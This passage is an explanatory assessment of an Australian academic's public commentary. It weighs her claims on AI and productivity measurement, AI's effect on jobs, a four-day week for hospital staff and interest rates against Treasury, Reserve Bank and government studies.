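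Treasury also did not draw the conclusion she feared, as the same chapter argues for more investment in digital technology and skills. It did lower its assumption for long-run productivity growth from 1.5% to 1.2% a year, but it based the new figure on the average of the previous 20 years, not on job advertisements. At 1.5%, the economy would be about 9.5% larger in 2062–63 than at 1.2%. If official figures understate productivity, the error could therefore do far more harm than a misleading graph.

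### Advertisements and actual use

Her general point is better than her example. When an accountant starts using a chatbot in an existing job, no one posts a job advertisement, so a researcher can count every advertisement correctly and still learn little about how many people use AI.

Evidence for this came the following year in *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2024), an Australian Treasury speech about advertisements on SEEK, the country's largest job site. It counted a position as an AI job if the advertisement named one specialised AI skill, such as the programming tool PyTorch, or two general ones. By that definition, AI jobs made up 0.06% of advertisements in 2017, 0.2% at their peak in 2021 and 0.17% in early 2024. The share of advertisements containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" fell by a third between 2022 and 2024.

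ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Australians' Google searches for AI tripled over the following months. Yet job advertisements alone would have suggested that AI use was falling. The AI share of advertisements is also uncertain, because another company's data put it at 0.4% in 2022, about twice the SEEK estimate.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) gives a better idea of how workplaces were using AI. It reports a mid-2025 survey of 105 mostly medium and large firms. Two-thirds had adopted AI in some form, but nearly 40% made only minimal use of it, for tasks such as summarising emails. Employees, rather than their employers, often led adoption. *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), a government study by Jobs and Skills Australia, also reports "shadow" use by individual workers, and none of these uses requires a firm to hire anyone.

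The Reserve Bank's article also supports her on investment. Many firms now rent software by subscription, which counts as a running cost rather than investment in official data. Firms also spend money on retraining staff and redesigning their processes, and statisticians have found this spending hard to measure.

### Are there hidden gains?

In an invented example, a firm's staff work 180,000 hours a year and produce output worth $9 million, or $50 an hour. One year, a tenth of the staff stop their normal work to reorganise the firm around an AI system. Output falls to $8.1 million, and measured labour productivity falls to $45 an hour. If the reorganisation is worth $900,000 to the firm, productivity has not really fallen, because those staff produced something that the statistics leave out. The next year, the staff produce $9.9 million in the same number of hours, or $55 an hour. Measured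 productivity rises by 22% that year, although the true rise over the two years is 10%.

Economists call this the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Treasury described the same pattern in 2023, saying that statistics may understate productivity in the early years of a technology and show a surge later.

But if the reorganisation fails, the first year's figures are the same. Output is still $45 an hour, and that figure leaves nothing out. Poor measurement therefore makes a hidden gain possible, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

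Ilyushina praised the report for admitting that current methods cope badly with disruptive technology. She did not mention that, in the same discussion, Treasury judged that measurement problems probably explain little of the productivity slowdown so far. The timing supports Treasury's view, since Australian productivity growth began to slow in the mid-2000s, long before generative AI, and all the G7 economies had a similar slowdown.

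Firms in the Reserve Bank's survey suggest a simpler reason why heavy spending on technology has done so little for productivity. Much of the money went on protection against cyberattacks and on replacing software near the end of its life. They needed these upgrades to keep operating, but generally did not expect them to raise productivity on their own. They also reported mixed returns from AI. In October 2026 the bank's deputy governor, Andrew Hauser, attributed the long weakness in productivity to both regulation and too little business investment in technology, capital and innovation, according to International Business Times' *Government Red Tape or Big Business Inaction* (2026).

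Investment in data centres, one part of the AI boom, is now easy to see in official figures. The economy grew by 0.3% in the September quarter of 2026, and Mitchell (2026), in *Australian national accounts*, identifies private investment tied to the expansion of data centres as the main contributor. Data centres consist of buildings and machines, which Ilyushina said statisticians measure well. Spending on them gives little indication of whether a chatbot is useful to an accountant.

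Her fear that governments would underrate the gains from AI looks less pressing than it did, since estimates vary so widely that a government could just as easily overrate them. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* reports that Treasury, in a brief, put the possible gain at 1.2% a year by 2030 but stressed that the benefits could take decades to arrive. The 2023 report assumed the same rate for productivity growth from all causes. A more cautious 2026 paper, described by the finance site Switzer, includes a scenario in which AI spreads slowly and productivity growth stays at its current underlying rate of 0.5% to 0.8%.

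### AI as a creator of jobs

A month after her comment on the graph, Ilyushina was much happier with the government. In *Employment White Paper*, an RMIT University notice about a federal plan for the labour market, she welcomed the plan's "refreshingly positive outlook" and its view of AI as a creator of jobs. She also noted that the plan cited MIT research in which AI raised the productivity of mid-level workers by 37%.

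That figure needs scaling down before it applies to a whole job. If AI makes a worker 37% more productive at tasks that take up a fifth of the week, and no more productive at the rest, the worker's overall productivity rises by about 6%. If only a third of workers use it, the average gain across all workers is about 2%, which would still be valuable.

The fullest Australian evidence on jobs is the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia*, published in July 2026. Its researchers ranked occupations by how far generative AI could automate their tasks. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% (roughly 1.7% a year) in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% (roughly 2.8% a year) in the least exposed fifth.

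AI may not be the reason for the gap. Many of the most exposed jobs are clerical, and routine office work was already declining before ChatGPT. So the researchers tested whether the relationship between exposure and job growth had changed, using a statistical model of 355 occupations with data from 2015 onwards. They estimated that employment in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 2% below its earlier trend by February 2026.

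This estimate loses statistical significance when the researchers use either of two other measures of exposure or exclude the pandemic from the earlier period. But the negative relationship is clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if firms take time to adjust their staffing. The department treats the result as a reason to keep watching, not as proof of job losses.

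A job's exposure to AI is a poor guide to whether employment in it will fall. Software developers are among the most exposed workers, yet their employment has risen by 25% since November 2022, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Australia's labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI* (2026). AI may have helped by making each developer more useful, or demand for software may have grown for other reasons.

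*Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), a Reserve Bank staff note from November, also finds little disruption so far, with tentative signs of weakness among younger workers in exposed occupations. Major warns that exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, not whether any employer has adopted it or changed its hiring. The department's study has the same gap, and it does not measure productivity. Ilyushina's 2023 complaint therefore still applies to some of the best evidence available.

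These studies are consistent with her optimism about jobs, in that the mass losses people feared had not appeared by early 2026. Neither study shows whether AI has created more jobs than it has removed.

### A shorter week for nurses and doctors

Ilyushina's longest piece of public commentary outside blockchain is about burnout in health care. It appeared on The Conversation in November 2023, and RMIT University republished it as *A 4-day week might not work in health care*. She began with a staffing crisis in which nearly 20% of Australian hospital staff left their jobs in 2022.

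The usual four-day week follows what its supporters call the 100-80-100 model, in which workers receive 100% of their pay for 80% of their hours and in return produce 100% of their former output, so output per hour has to rise by 25%. An office might manage this by cutting meetings, but it would be harder in a hospital, where much of the output consists of somebody being there.

Keeping one nurse on a ward around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each. At 32 hours each, it takes 5.25 nurses, which is 25% more on full pay. Ilyushina acknowledged that hospitals need staff seven days a week and that many nurses work six or seven days in a row, so she proposed using the four-day week as a guide to shorter hours in general rather than moving everyone to four days. She suggested that specialist doctors, who average 50 hours a week, might drop to 40, and that nurses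 could have shorter shifts, more consistent starting times and fewer consecutive working days.

To show the benefits of shorter hours, she cited a pilot by Cambridge University and the campaign group 4 Day Week Global, in which 71% of participants felt less burnt out and resignations fell by 57%. The employers had volunteered, probably because they expected a shorter week to suit them. The pilot had no comparison group of similar firms that kept to five days, so the fall in resignations could partly reflect a wider decline during those months. Participants reported their own burnout and had an interest in keeping the extra day off. Ilyushina herself said that most trials of the four-day week have taken place in offices.

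Even if the 57% figure applied fully to hospitals, the savings might not cover the cost of extra staff. Among 100 workers, annual departures would fall from 20 to about nine. Ilyushina wrote that replacing a highly specialised health professional can cost up to twice their annual salary. At twice the salary, the hospital would save about 23 salaries a year but pay 25 for the additional workers it needs. If replacement costs one year's salary, it would save only 11. Fewer mistakes and less sick leave might cover the gap, but she gave no estimate of either. She conceded that cutting hours would be hard at first because of existing shortages, and that staff can take months or years to recover from burnout.

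Better rosters are the strongest part of her proposal. A hospital can give nurses regular starting times and avoid seven-day runs of shifts without cutting anyone's total hours, so it does not need to find many more nurses first.

Shorter shifts are less tiring, but they mean more trips to work and fewer free days, a trade-off that Ilyushina did not discuss. A nurse who works 36 hours a week in 12-hour shifts works three days and has four off. In eight-hour shifts, the same hours take four and a half days. Free days are much of the attraction of a four-day week. Ilyushina suggested that shifts of four or eight hours could appeal to part-timers and retired staff, which makes them more promising as an option than as a requirement for all staff.

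Cutting official hours may not cut the hours people actually work. Australians already do an extra 3.6 hours of unpaid work a week, according to Switzer's *What happened to productivity when these 15 Australian companies switched* (2026). A worker who dropped a 7.6-hour day but did another 3.6 unpaid hours to catch up would gain only about half a day off.

### Interest rates in 2024

In February 2024, RMIT offered Ilyushina's views on the Reserve Bank's first meeting under a new timetable, which cut the number of meetings from 11 a year to eight. She predicted that with fewer meetings, each change in rates might be more drastic. She also mentioned unattributed predictions that rates might stay at their high level for as long as five years. She did not endorse them, but said mortgage repayments would be unsustainable if they came true. She said she hoped inflation and rates would both fall,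 or at least rise more slowly, within years if not months.

The bank cut rates three times in 2025, so the five-year prediction failed after about a year. The bank then began raising rates, and Mitchell, a fierce critic of the bank, counts five increases in 2026. The Centre for Future Work's *The RBA's inflation obsession* attacked the latest increase on 1 December.

Her prediction of bigger steps has not held up well. The cuts in 2025 were the usual quarter of a percentage point each. Under the new timetable of eight meetings a year, the bank can still move rates by two percentage points a year in steps of that size, so it needs larger steps only when it wants to move faster. Five increases in 2026 suggest that it still prefers to move often.

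These brief remarks were outside her research, and much of what she said was about household budgets. She thought new tax cuts would barely offset higher prices, which people could not easily avoid because so many of the increases were in essentials.

### Where her comments appear

Most of Ilyushina's public comments come from notices that offer academics to journalists. These cover AI, employment and interest rates, and one from June 2023 covers banks that restrict payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. In that notice, RMIT University's *Banking bans are not the answer to crypto scams*, she warned that blanket bans could push customers towards riskier offshore providers. The risk is real, but a ban may also stop some victims from paying scammers, and she gave no figures to compare the two effects. In October 2023 a release on Medianet (2023), a service that distributes announcements to newsrooms,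 listed her and two colleagues as experts on the regulation of digital currencies.

A notice that an academic is available does not show that any journalist called. Her article on health care, her earlier piece for Cointelegraph Magazine and her July 2024 interview on Talking Tech are stronger evidence that she had an audience. Startup Daily and State of Digital Publishing also have author pages for her.

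Between June 2023 and July 2024 she commented or gave an interview about once every two months, on subjects ranging from scams to nurses' rosters. The public record has no dated article or interview from 2025 or 2026, when far more Australian data on AI and jobs became available.
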